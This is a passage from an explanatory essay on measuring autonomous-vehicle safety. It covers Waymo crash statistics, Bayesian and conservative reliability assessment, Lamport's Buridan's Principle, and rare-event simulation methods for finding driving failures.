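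The IIHS study also has limits. It is a preprint, it relies on subjective judgments about which crashes a reasonable person would report, and Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage because it compares only the mix of crash types, so it can include every company that files reports. Its results agree with Waymo's on intersections and single-vehicle crashes, but a mix of crash types cannot show whether a company crashes less often overall.

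Critics also cite citywide totals. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) points out that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. This is weak evidence against Waymo. The company estimates that it has prevented 55 serious-injury crashes in its history, across five cities, and other causes can easily change one city's yearly total by more than Waymo's effect there.

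### How far this answers Kalra and Paddock

In the mailing-list discussion that included Koopman's criticisms, Derek Jones (2025) asked why Kalra and Paddock had assumed only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. He called the 400-year figure "just silly".

Waymo's record supports part of his objection. Its thousands of cars have already driven more than the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to detect a 20% reduction in injuries, and the actual reduction is about four times as large. Waymo has shown that its cars do better on injuries and airbag crashes than the average human driver on the streets where they operate.

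But Waymo chose those streets. Its comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five cities in it gets much snow. According to Jacobs, half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes. The company can also withdraw its cars from conditions they handle badly. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how the cars deal with construction sites. That was sensible, but a record built this way is weak evidence of how the cars would do on roads where Waymo doesn't yet trust them.

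The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. Waymo cites a tougher comparison from a 25-million-mile insurance study it did with the insurer Swiss Re. Compared with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety features, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

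Adding the cities together hides large differences between them. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, 71% lower in Phoenix and 65% lower in Los Angeles. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, so leaving it out lowers the overall reduction from 82% to 73%. If Waymo expands mainly into cities with safer roads, the overall reduction could shrink even if the cars drove just as well.

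Waymo's mileage data raise a similar problem because they combine miles from all its software and hardware releases. Waymo argues that safety researchers do the same when they study automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. This is reasonable for measuring a technology's average effect, but it doesn't show how safe the current version is, which is what a robotaxi passenger wants to know.

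In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo drove about 51 million miles. Human drivers would have had roughly 190 injury crashes over that distance, and 11 that caused serious injury or death, so three months of driving would be enough to test a new version on injuries. At the national rate, though, human drivers would cause only 0.6 deaths over the same distance, which is too few to compare. A comparison of deaths has to combine miles from different versions, either by assuming that the changes made no difference or by using Bayesian methods that give old miles less weight.

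Waymo's crash figures reflect the work of human agents as well as the cars. When a car is in a confusing situation, it can ask an agent for information, and Waymo says this is part of why it has been able to expand safely. The figures may not predict what would happen if each agent had to help many more cars.

### Faults that a crash rate can miss

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo because one of its cars had passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reports that the cars kept illegally passing school buses in Austin after several attempted fixes. These violations count toward the crash rate only if a car hits something. Waymo's figures for Austin show no serious injuries, although its cars there repeatedly broke a rule meant to protect children.

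In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened another investigation, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, and the National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating the crash.

In May Waymo recalled 3,791 driverless cars because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). All these cars had the same fault, so one storm could have triggered it in many of them on the same day. A fleet can drive for a long time in dry weather without showing such a fault.

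### Who caused the crashes

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12 more, one hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. The review concludes that Waymo could not have prevented most of the 78 crashes, and that its mistakes were nearly always due to excessive caution, such as stopping in the wrong place.

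Excessive caution can still hurt people. In October 2025 a Waymo car not cleared for freeways took a wrong turn onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car, because police data also leave out human-driven cars that weren't hit. This treats both kinds of car the same way, but it would hide the harm if robotaxis stopped in dangerous places more often than people do.

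According to the available accounts, both known deaths followed mistakes by other drivers. The first was that of a 27-year-old man in San Francisco in January 2025, in what NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. According to *Waymo Crash Data*, a page by the law firm DAM Firm, a Tesla travelling at about 98 miles per hour hit several vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo.

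The second was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. Waymo wrote in its report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, that its car was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The motorcyclist fell into the road, where a passing car struck him and drove away. This is Waymo's own account and does not establish who was at fault.

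Uber's test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, but a human safety driver was sitting at the wheel.

Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault, so it doesn't have to adjust the human benchmark for fault. If both of the later deaths were excluded because Waymo apparently did not cause them, the benchmark would also have to exclude everyone who was merely hit by somebody else, and the mileage required would go up again.

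### From injuries to deaths

Deaths are too rare to compare, so serious injuries are a natural substitute. If serious crashes have fallen by 95%, deaths may have fallen by about as much.

The two deaths give some reason to doubt this. By Waymo's definition, both crashes should be among the three in the table that caused serious injury or death. Even on the higher estimate, human drivers would have been involved in about 5.4 deaths over 271.3 million miles. A 95% reduction would leave 0.28 expected deaths, and the chance of seeing two or more would be only about 3%. Two deaths are too few to measure a rate, but they suggest that deaths have fallen less steeply than serious injuries. A plausible reason is that a careful robotaxi can avoid causing crashes but can do very little about a speeding car that hits it at a red light.

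The count of three may also be too low, because Waymo classifies these injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90% instead of 95%.

Waymo researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers in simulation with Waymo's system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause now. The simulations cannot reveal new kinds of deaths that the cars might cause, because they included only crashes that human drivers had already had.

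### Evidence that came after release

In the same mailing-list discussion, Lorenzo Strigini (2025), who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, answered Jones's objection about the size of the fleet. Kalra and Paddock asked whether test driving could show that a car is safe enough to be allowed on the roads in large numbers, which is a different question from whether a car that has already driven on a large scale has turned out to be safe. Strigini draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators can see from past records that most types of airliner have few accidents. When they certify a new type, they still have to work out whether it is one of the rare ones that will kill many passengers before its makers find the faults.

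Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and that year its cars drove 74,000 miles there without a human at the wheel. Over that distance, human drivers would on average have about 0.14 injury crashes and cause fewer than 0.001 deaths. Waymo had also tested its cars with human supervisors, but a good supervisor prevents some of the crashes that the tests needed to count. Waymo's cars drove nearly all of the 271.3 million miles after 2020.

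The service grew slowly at first, somewhat like the pilot studies Kalra and Paddock recommended, which limited the number of people exposed to risk while there was little evidence. Another RAND study argued for releasing self-driving cars early, even if they are only slightly safer than human drivers, because more people would die while waiting for better ones. Strigini notes that this raises an ethical question about transferring risk between present and future road users.

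Before each software release, Waymo assembles a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It does not rely on its crash record to approve the software, but uses that record afterwards to check the safety case's conclusion.

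## Can testing ever show that a failure has probability zero?

The rule of three gives an approximate upper confidence bound of 3/n on a car's crash rate after n clean miles. The exact 95% bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because 0.05^(1/n) is less than 1 for every finite n, this is always above zero.

A better statistical method would not help, because a 95% bound may be too low in at most 5% of tests. If a method gave a lower bound than this one after a test with no failures, it would break that limit for any car whose true failure rate lay between the two bounds. Such a car would have more than a 5% chance of finishing the test without a failure, and each time it did, the method's bound would be too low.

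Miles driven without a failure cannot alone show that the failure has probability zero. Someone can reach that conclusion only if they gave it some probability before testing.

### Starting with some belief in a perfect car

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing their beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and then updates it with the results. Suppose the assessor gives probability π to the car being perfect, meaning its failure rate is exactly zero, and the remaining 1 − π to a single alternative, a failure rate of λ per mile.

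A perfect car is certain to finish n miles without a failure. The imperfect car does so with probability (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is about e^(−λn). By Bayes' theorem, the assessor's belief in perfection after a clean test is

π / (π + (1 − π)e^(−λn))

The denominator is the probability of a clean test that the assessor would have given beforehand. As failure-free miles accumulate, e^(−λn) shrinks towards zero and the belief rises towards 1. The belief can pass 95% or 99.9% but never reaches 1, and a single failure reduces it to zero permanently.

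Suppose the assessor starts with a 10% belief that the car's failure rate is zero, and the car then drives 275 million miles without a failure. If the alternative is one failure per 100 million miles, an imperfect car had only a 6.4% chance of producing this record, and the assessor's belief rises to about 63%. If the alternative is one failure per 10 billion miles, an imperfect car had a 97% chance of producing the same record, and the belief stays near 10%. Reaching 95% would take 514 million failure-free miles in the first case and 51 billion in the second.

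Few assessors would think that only two rates are possible. Suppose the assessor spreads the 90% evenly over every rate from zero to 1 in 100 million. Some of those rates are too low for the test to rule out, so 275 million miles without a failure raise the belief in perfection only to about 25%. Reaching 95% takes about 17 billion miles.

An assessor can also accidentally rule out a failure rate of zero. The uniform prior, a common choice for someone with no opinion, spreads belief evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1. It therefore gives any single rate, including zero, a probability of zero, and the probability of a zero failure rate stays there however far the car drives. Zhao and colleagues found that this prior leads to the same required mileage as Kalra and Paddock's formula, to within one mile.

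So a clean test can make people confident that a car is perfect only if they already thought perfection was possible and thought an imperfect car would be fairly bad. The formula divides the belief held before the test by the chance of passing it, so belief in perfection can rise from 10% to 95% only if the assessor gave the car at most a 10.5% chance of a clean test. If the failures are deaths, the assessor let the car onto public roads while believing it had at least an 89% chance of killing somebody during the test.

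Even certainty that the failure rate is zero would not prove that the car is safe at every speed. A car that fails only at one exact speed is as sure to pass a test at randomly drawn speeds as a car with no fault, so a clean record doesn't change the relative probability of the two. If the assessor's initial 10% was 6% for no fault and 4% for a fault at a single speed, the 63% after the test is 38% for no fault and 25% for the single-speed fault.

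### Why very reliable software is hard to believe in

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied this kind of reasoning to software with extreme reliability requirements. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they recalled that requirements for less than one failure in a billion hours had directly prompted the work. Such a strict limit can be reasonable, because if one critical system fails once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

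Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, first worked out how much a perfect record is worth to an observer with no prior opinion. They represented this ignorance by a flat prior over the failure rate λ. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). A program with rate λ survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt), and averaging this over the observer's belief gives

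t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. It would have a 50% chance of running for another billion hours only after it had already run for a billion hours, or 114,000 years, without failing.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, so they also considered observers who already had beliefs about the program's reliability. Their example requires an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts a thousand hours. Before the test, one observer who ends up satisfied gave the program a 45.8% chance of running for a million hours, and another gave it 49.9%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who believes in a million-hour system after a thousand-hour test must have believed in it before the test.

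This claim is slightly too strong. Suppose an observer gives the program a 50% chance of failing in its first thousand hours and a 25% chance of lasting more than a million. If the program survives a thousand-hour test, the 25% rises to 50%. But this observer expected the program to be either very good or quite bad. Developers usually expect safety-critical software to pass its final test, so a pass raises their confidence only a little.

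The belief then has to come from somewhere other than the test, such as the track record of the method the developers used. If an observer starts with no opinion about a method and it has worked all n times it was used, the probability that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still an 8% chance that the next program misses its target. Littlewood and Strigini add that most methods have little numerical evidence of success at this level, and that nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

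Fixing faults as they appear doesn't produce enough confidence either. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Developers who removed every fault they saw would leave nearly all of these rare faults in place, and each repair might introduce a new fault.

Littlewood and Strigini thought a Bayesian could combine several kinds of evidence into a result better than any one of them, but not dramatically better. They did not deny that extremely reliable systems exist. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew this from years of operation, which doesn't help someone who has to approve a new system before it is used.

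Their most practical suggestion was to design systems so that nobody has to rely on such software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection has to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

### Finding the worst prior

In 2025, Strigini still held that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence people can have beforehand. He considers this a more realistic way to reason about cars than Kalra and Paddock's, because nobody would develop a self-driving car without precautions that give some grounds for confidence. The difficulty is giving credit for those precautions without inventing beliefs that nobody can justify.

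*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, with a probability for every range of failure rates. Assessors often pick a standard curve because it looks plausible or makes the algebra easy, and the curve contains assumptions they never meant to make. These assumptions may hardly matter when the data include many failures, but they can determine the answer when there are none.

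Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the main example, the assessor states only two beliefs about the car's death rate per mile:

1. With probability θ, the rate is at or below an engineering target ε. The example sets ε at 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the human benchmark.
2. The rate is certainly no lower than a floor of 1 in 10¹⁵, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect.

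Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. The method finds the one that, after the test, gives the lowest confidence that the car's death rate is at or below the benchmark rate p.

It is possible to see where the worst prior has to put its probability. The doubtful share, 1 − θ, can go anywhere above the target. Between the target and the benchmark it would make the claim true, and far above the benchmark a clean test would soon discredit it. It does the most damage just above the benchmark, where the claim is false but the car has its best chance of passing. The favourable share, θ, helps least if it sits exactly at the target, since an even better car would be likelier to pass. The lowest possible confidence after n clean miles is therefore

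θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives the miles required:

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the car meets the target needs 69 million failure-free miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. One who starts at 10% needs 476 million. The two methods give the same mileage when this initial confidence, θ, is about 49%, and an assessor who starts at 95% doesn't need to test.

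The comparison is a little unfair to Kalra and Paddock, because only Zhao and colleagues' 95% is a probability that the car meets the benchmark. The saving of 206 million miles also depends on a 90% belief that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and showing that level of safety by mileage alone would take about 27.5 billion failure-free miles.

The main question is whether anyone can justify a 90% belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the car's separate safety system, which engineers can verify by conventional means if it doesn't use machine learning. The assessor would look at how many similar systems, verified in the same way, had no safety faults after long use, and then lower the figure somewhat out of caution. This is sensible, but it requires a history of similar systems, and the first companies to build driverless cars had very little such history.

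Someone who was 90% confident beforehand that the car met the target needs 69 million miles without a death, but about 1.6 billion if there is one. The increase is this large because one death moves the favourable 90% of the worst prior from the target to the floor, a death rate of 1 in 10¹⁵. A car that safe would almost never have killed anyone by then, so the death counts heavily against it. By the same method, two deaths, the number in Waymo's record, raise the requirement to about 3 billion miles, compared with 578 million for an ordinary confidence bound at the same benchmark.

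Much of that increase comes from the choice of floor. If the assessor were sure that no car could do better than 1 death in 100 billion miles, the mileage required after two deaths would fall from 3 billion to about 1.4 billion. The floor hardly affects the requirement while nobody has died, so an assessor could easily choose it carelessly and not realize its importance until after the second death.

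This method also cannot show that the failure probability is zero. The floor on the failure rate is above zero, and with these two beliefs no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the rate is below the target ε. Zhao and colleagues say they don't set the target to zero because even a long history of successful verification could not distinguish systems with no design faults from systems whose faults cause failures extremely rarely. Other versions of the method address claims that software has no faults, but they too need a prior probability that it has none.

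Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst prior used in a conservative assessment depends on the question and does not describe what the assessor actually believes. If the question is whether the car beats the benchmark, the worst rate is one just above the benchmark. If the question is how many deaths to expect, the worst rate is roughly 1/n, which is high enough to do harm but low enough that a test of n miles could have missed it. An assessor who reuses the worst prior from one question for the other will get an answer that is too optimistic.

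### When the car or its surroundings change

All of this assumes that people will use the same car that was tested, on the same kind of roads. In a 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues extended the method to cars that are moved to a new city or given updated software. The assessor adds one more belief, the probability φ that the new situation is no more dangerous than the old one.

Suppose the car has driven 69 million clean miles in the first city, which is just enough for a 90% believer. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no worse, the car needs no new miles there. If φ is 99%, it needs about 19 million clean miles in the second city. If φ is 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the first city required.

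Extra evidence can leave the car with more to prove because the assessor holds a 90% belief about the first city directly, but knows about the second only by comparison. The worst prior assigns the 20% doubt to a car that is almost perfect in the first city and slightly worse than human drivers in the second. Such a car would produce clean miles in the first city, so those miles cannot count against this possibility. An extremely long clean record there can even increase the number of miles the car needs in the second city, because it makes it more plausible that the car is unusually safe in the first.

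Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied a change of season with the same car in the same city. They treat winter and summer as two probability distributions over driving scenarios, because the same scenarios occur in both seasons but with different frequencies. In their example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The claim being assessed is that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The assessor starts with 80% confidence that the car meets a target ten times stricter in each season.

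With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the worst-case confidence is 84.4%. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios raise it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse. The paper offers the 14% and 9% as support for the 90% confidence but doesn't derive the 90% from them. A car could also handle rain well and fail in low summer sun, in which case counting difficult scenarios would be misleading. For a car moving from summer to winter, the assumption that the new conditions are no worse would be hard to defend.

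Assessors also need to know what kind of failures occurred. A safety monitor can fail by braking for nothing or by missing a real danger, and many logs record only that it failed. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. They also describe a proposal called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company releases its cars in stages. Each stage exposes few enough people to keep the risk acceptable on current evidence, and the miles driven without failure then justify a larger stage. Like Kalra and Paddock's pilot studies, this approach relies on evidence from use, and it sets the size of each stage by calculation.

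### Failures that have probability zero and still happen

Even if an assessor knew that the probability of failure during a test was exactly zero, some states could still cause a failure, such as the single speed of 20 metres per second at which the braking program divides by zero. Whether this matters depends on how people will use the car.

A change in driving conditions does not by itself give the failure a positive probability. If drivers in another country choose their speeds from a different continuous distribution, the probability of driving at exactly 20 metres per second is still zero. The failure has a positive probability when that exact value does. Rounding sensor readings has this effect, and cruise control can too, because it holds a car at a set speed.

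Some exact values, such as zero, recur in almost every system. A stationary car has a speed of exactly zero, and two copies of one sensor reading differ by exactly zero. A program that divides by the car's speed could pass any number of tests at randomly drawn speeds and then fail the first time the car stops. Testers can test such values on purpose, but only if they think of them.

An attacker can also pick a failing state on purpose. An automatic search for inputs that make the software perform badly can find such a state too, which is one reason to run such a search before an attacker does.

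In other cases, people who claim only a low failure rate can safely ignore the failure. It will almost surely never occur if the value comes from a continuous physical process, the software receives it without rounding, no special value recurs, and nobody is trying to cause the failure.

However, physical systems rarely fail at a single isolated point. States very close to a failing state usually behave almost as badly, and if the system has to meet a deadline, that can be enough to count as a failure.

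### Buridan's Principle

In the puzzle of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport applied the puzzle to machines in *Buridan's Principle* (1984), which argues that no device can be sure of making a yes-or-no decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on an input that varies continuously.

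He assumes only that the donkey's position after t seconds depends continuously on where it started. The bales are at positions 0 and 1. A donkey that starts at 0 stays at 0, and one that starts at 1 stays at 1. A continuous function that takes the values 0 and 1 also takes every value in between, so some starting positions leave the donkey between the bales after t seconds. These starting positions form a range of nonzero width, however large t is.

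The same reasoning applies to a driver who stops at a railway crossing without a gate and decides whether to cross before the train. A driver who arrives early enough gets across, and one who arrives after the train has to wait. If the car's position when the train arrives depends continuously on the driver's arrival time, some arrival times in between leave the car on the track.

A simple model shows how wide the range is. Let x measure how far a system is from perfect balance between two choices, and suppose the imbalance grows at a rate of 10 per second:

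dx/dt = 10x, so x(t) = x(0)e^(10t)

The system has decided once x reaches 1 or −1. It is still undecided after t seconds if x(0) lies between −e^(−10t) and e^(−10t). If the starting states are spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, a share e^(−10t) of them leaves the system undecided after t seconds.

| Time allowed | Share of starting states still undecided |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 37% |
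| 1 second | 45 in a million |
| 2 seconds | 2 in a billion |
| 3 seconds | 9 in 100 trillion |

Only one starting state, x = 0, never leads to a decision, and it has probability zero, so failure to decide is a measure-zero event when there is no deadline. A two-second deadline makes it a rare event, because a band of states around zero then fails, at a rate of about 2 in a billion. If a million cars each made a thousand such decisions a day, about two decisions would miss the deadline every day.

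Lamport writes on his web page about *Buridan's Principle* that donkeys rarely starve from indecision only because the chance of one standing in just the right spot is infinitesimal. A donkey has days to choose before it starves, but a driver at a crossing has only seconds. Lamport suspected that such indecision causes some serious accidents, but he had no data and wrote that nobody knows whether such an accident happens once in an eon or once a year.

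The evidence from computers is better. A computer regularly has to determine whether a signal from another device arrived before or after a certain moment, and the signal's voltage changes continuously. If the circuit hasn't settled in time, it may pass on a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which some parts of the machine read as 0 and others as 1. Mendler and Stroup describe theoretical and laboratory work on this state, which can last indefinitely before the circuit settles on 0 or 1. Many engineers refused for years to believe in the problem, and Lamport thinks some computers probably failed once or twice a week before designers recognised it.

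Designers now deal with indecision by allowing more time. In a well-designed circuit, the chance of indecision falls exponentially with time, as in the table, so a short extra wait makes it negligible compared with other kinds of failure. In the example, each additional 0.23 seconds cuts the chance by a factor of ten. Engineers learn this by analysing the circuit. By the rule of three, one car making a thousand decisions a day would need about 4,000 years of testing without a failure to show a rate as low as 2 in a billion.

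People who hear of the principle usually suggest ways around it. One is to stop the car whenever the driver can't decide, but then the driver has to decide whether they are undecided, which raises the same problem. Another is to add random noise to shake the system out of balance. Lamport replies that random vibrations are as likely to push a system towards the balance point as away from it, so the donkey can still starve by accident, although noise makes it harder to starve it deliberately.

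An adversary can still make long delays much more likely. Lamport reports that a test circuit designed to search for points of indecision can delay another circuit's decision for milliseconds, even though that decision normally takes less than a microsecond. In the example, an attacker who could set the starting state to within a trillionth of the balance point would delay the decision for about 2.8 seconds, so the system would miss a two-second deadline every time.

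The principle allows for a car that never crashes. Lamport considers a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road, who has to pass it on the left or the right. If the driver keeps up speed, the car will hit the tree from some starting positions. If the driver slows down smoothly according to how close the car will come to the tree, the car can always stop in time, though it may then stand there for a long while before the driver picks a side. The universal claim "the car never hits the tree" can therefore be true if the driver gives up the deadline for choosing.

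Lamport's argument depends on continuity, which he regards as a general feature of physical systems but does not prove for all of them. Mathematical models can leave it out. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* uses differential equations to show that no device can always decide in time, but notes that some reasonable models that mix discrete and continuous variables do allow such a device. A hybrid system model of a car may contain a rule such as "brake if the distance is below 40 metres", which the model applies instantly at every distance. The electronics that carry out the rule take time to settle, and near 40 metres they may occasionally take too long.

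## Can simulation find rare failures with fewer tests?

A simulated car can crash without hurting anyone, and a company can run thousands of simulations at once. But plain random simulation, also called crude Monte Carlo, struggles with rare failures for the same reason as road testing. Engineers draw the traffic, weather and other conditions of each run at random, with realistic frequencies, and count the runs that end in failure. If the failure probability is p, they expect Np failures in N runs. As with counts of deaths on the road, the standard error, as a fraction of the estimate, is about

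1/√(Np)

Estimating a failure probability with an error of 10% requires observing about 100 failures. If the probability is 1 in 100 million per run, that takes about 10 billion simulated runs. At ten seconds per run, one processor would need about 3,200 years, and 10,000 processors would need nearly four months. The engineers would have to start again after each software update.

### Making failures common

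Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating failures more often than they occur and then reweighting the results to estimate the true rate. Suppose a car crashes only if the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the car's sensors miss it. If the two events are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run, the probability of a crash is 1 in 100 million per run.

The engineers change the simulation so that each event happens in one run out of ten, and one run in 100 ends in a crash. Hard braking and sensor failures are each 1,000 times too common, which makes crashes a million times too common, so each crash should count as a millionth of a crash. In 10,000 runs the engineers expect about 100 crashes, which count as 0.0001 of a crash in total. Dividing by the number of runs gives a crash rate of 1 in 100 million per run. The standard error is about 10%, the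 same as they would get from 10 billion runs of the original simulation.

In general, if conditions x have probability p(x) in the realistic simulation and q(x) in the altered one, a failure under those conditions gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of runs. It is correct on average because each failing x comes up with probability q(x) and counts p(x)/q(x), so it contributes p(x) on average. This works only if q(x) is above zero wherever the car can fail.

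The example is ideal because every crash has the same weight. If the weights differ greatly, a few heavy failures dominate the total and the estimate becomes erratic. The best altered simulation would draw only failing conditions, in their true proportions. Every run would fail with a weight equal to the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. But nobody can build this simulation without already knowing that probability, as O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). Engineers have to approximate the simulation instead, whether they are studying cars, insurance losses or the rare outputs of language models.

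### Searching for dangerous conditions

O'Kelly and his co-authors used the cross-entropy method, which finds an altered distribution in stages. It needs a safety score for each run, since a pass or a fail alone gives the search too little to go on. They used the shortest time to collision during the run, meaning how soon the car would have hit something if nobody had changed speed. The computer then repeats three steps:

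1. Run a few thousand simulations, at first with realistic conditions.
2. Pick out the most dangerous runs, such as the worst 1%.
3. Shift the distribution towards the conditions in those runs, giving more weight to conditions that are likely in real traffic.

After a fixed number of rounds, the computer estimates the failure probability by drawing new runs from the distribution that produced the most dangerous runs.

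They tested two driving programs among five other cars on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. One program relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with lasers, and the other on simulated camera images. Models trained on recordings of real traffic drove the other cars. The search led to conditions where those cars boxed in the tested car, and the ones behind it drove 20% faster.

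For the lidar program, O'Kelly and colleagues counted a time to collision of 0.14 seconds or less as a failure. They estimated the probability of failure at 12 in a million from 1.3 million plain runs. With 100,000 altered runs they got 20 in a million, with a standard error of 9, and with 100,000 plain runs they also got 20, with a standard error of 14. For the camera program, they set the limit at 0.22 seconds. They got 59 in a million from 50,000 altered runs, with a standard error of 18, and 113 from 50,000 plain runs, with a standard error of 46.

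O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, but that comparison leaves out the runs spent on the search. In the lidar test, which they used to tune the method, the search took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. If they had spent all 600,000 runs on plain simulation, the standard error would have been about 4.5 in a million, half the error they got. In the camera test, the search took only 20,000 runs, and plain simulation would have needed roughly 2.5 to 5 times as many runs in total for the same precision. The advantage should grow for rarer failures, because the number of runs plain simulation needs is inversely proportional to the probability of failure.

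A year later, two of the same researchers helped write *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019), which used multilevel splitting. This method approaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. A probability of 1 in 100 million, for example, can be split into eight steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. At each step the computer keeps the most dangerous tenth of the runs, copies them and changes the copies slightly, rejecting any change that makes a run too safe. The failure probability is the product of the eight fractions. If the runs at each step were independent, 7,200 per step, or about 58,000 altogether, would give an error of 10%. In practice the copies resemble each other, so the method needs more runs.

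Norden and colleagues then trained a neural network on the failures they had found to generate similar ones, and used it as the altered distribution for importance sampling. They tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's highway driver-assistance program, in the open-source simulator CARLA. They counted a time to collision below 0.1 seconds as a failure, which happened about once in 10,000 ten-second runs, or once in 1,250 miles. Plain simulation needed about 100 times as many runs as their method for the same precision, even with the search runs included in their method's total.

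Many of the failures happened when low sun or heavy rain blinded the camera. In one, OpenPilot's vision software was highly uncertain about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software made too little allowance for that uncertainty and accelerated into the car. Neither component would have looked badly broken if tested separately.

Each OpenPilot run covered about 200 metres. At the human death rate Kalra and Paddock used, there would be one death in about 740 million such runs, which is more than 70,000 times rarer than the failures Norden and colleagues measured. Norden and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for failures as rare as fatal crashes.

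Both searches also depend on near misses to lead them towards failures. The faulty braking program that ignores obstacles at speeds between 20 and 20.00002 metres per second produces no near misses. A run at 19.9 metres per second looks as safe as one at 15, so the search would find the fault only by luck. If the program fails at exactly one speed, importance sampling can't help, because that speed has probability zero under any continuous distribution the engineers choose.

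### Finding a failure without measuring its rate

Developers may not need a failure rate to fix a car if they can find its failures. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Researchers first used it on an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour.

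In their tests, a search algorithm controls the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. It loses points for every unlikely action and loses far more if the run ends without a collision. It therefore scores highest when it causes a collision through events that are as likely as possible.

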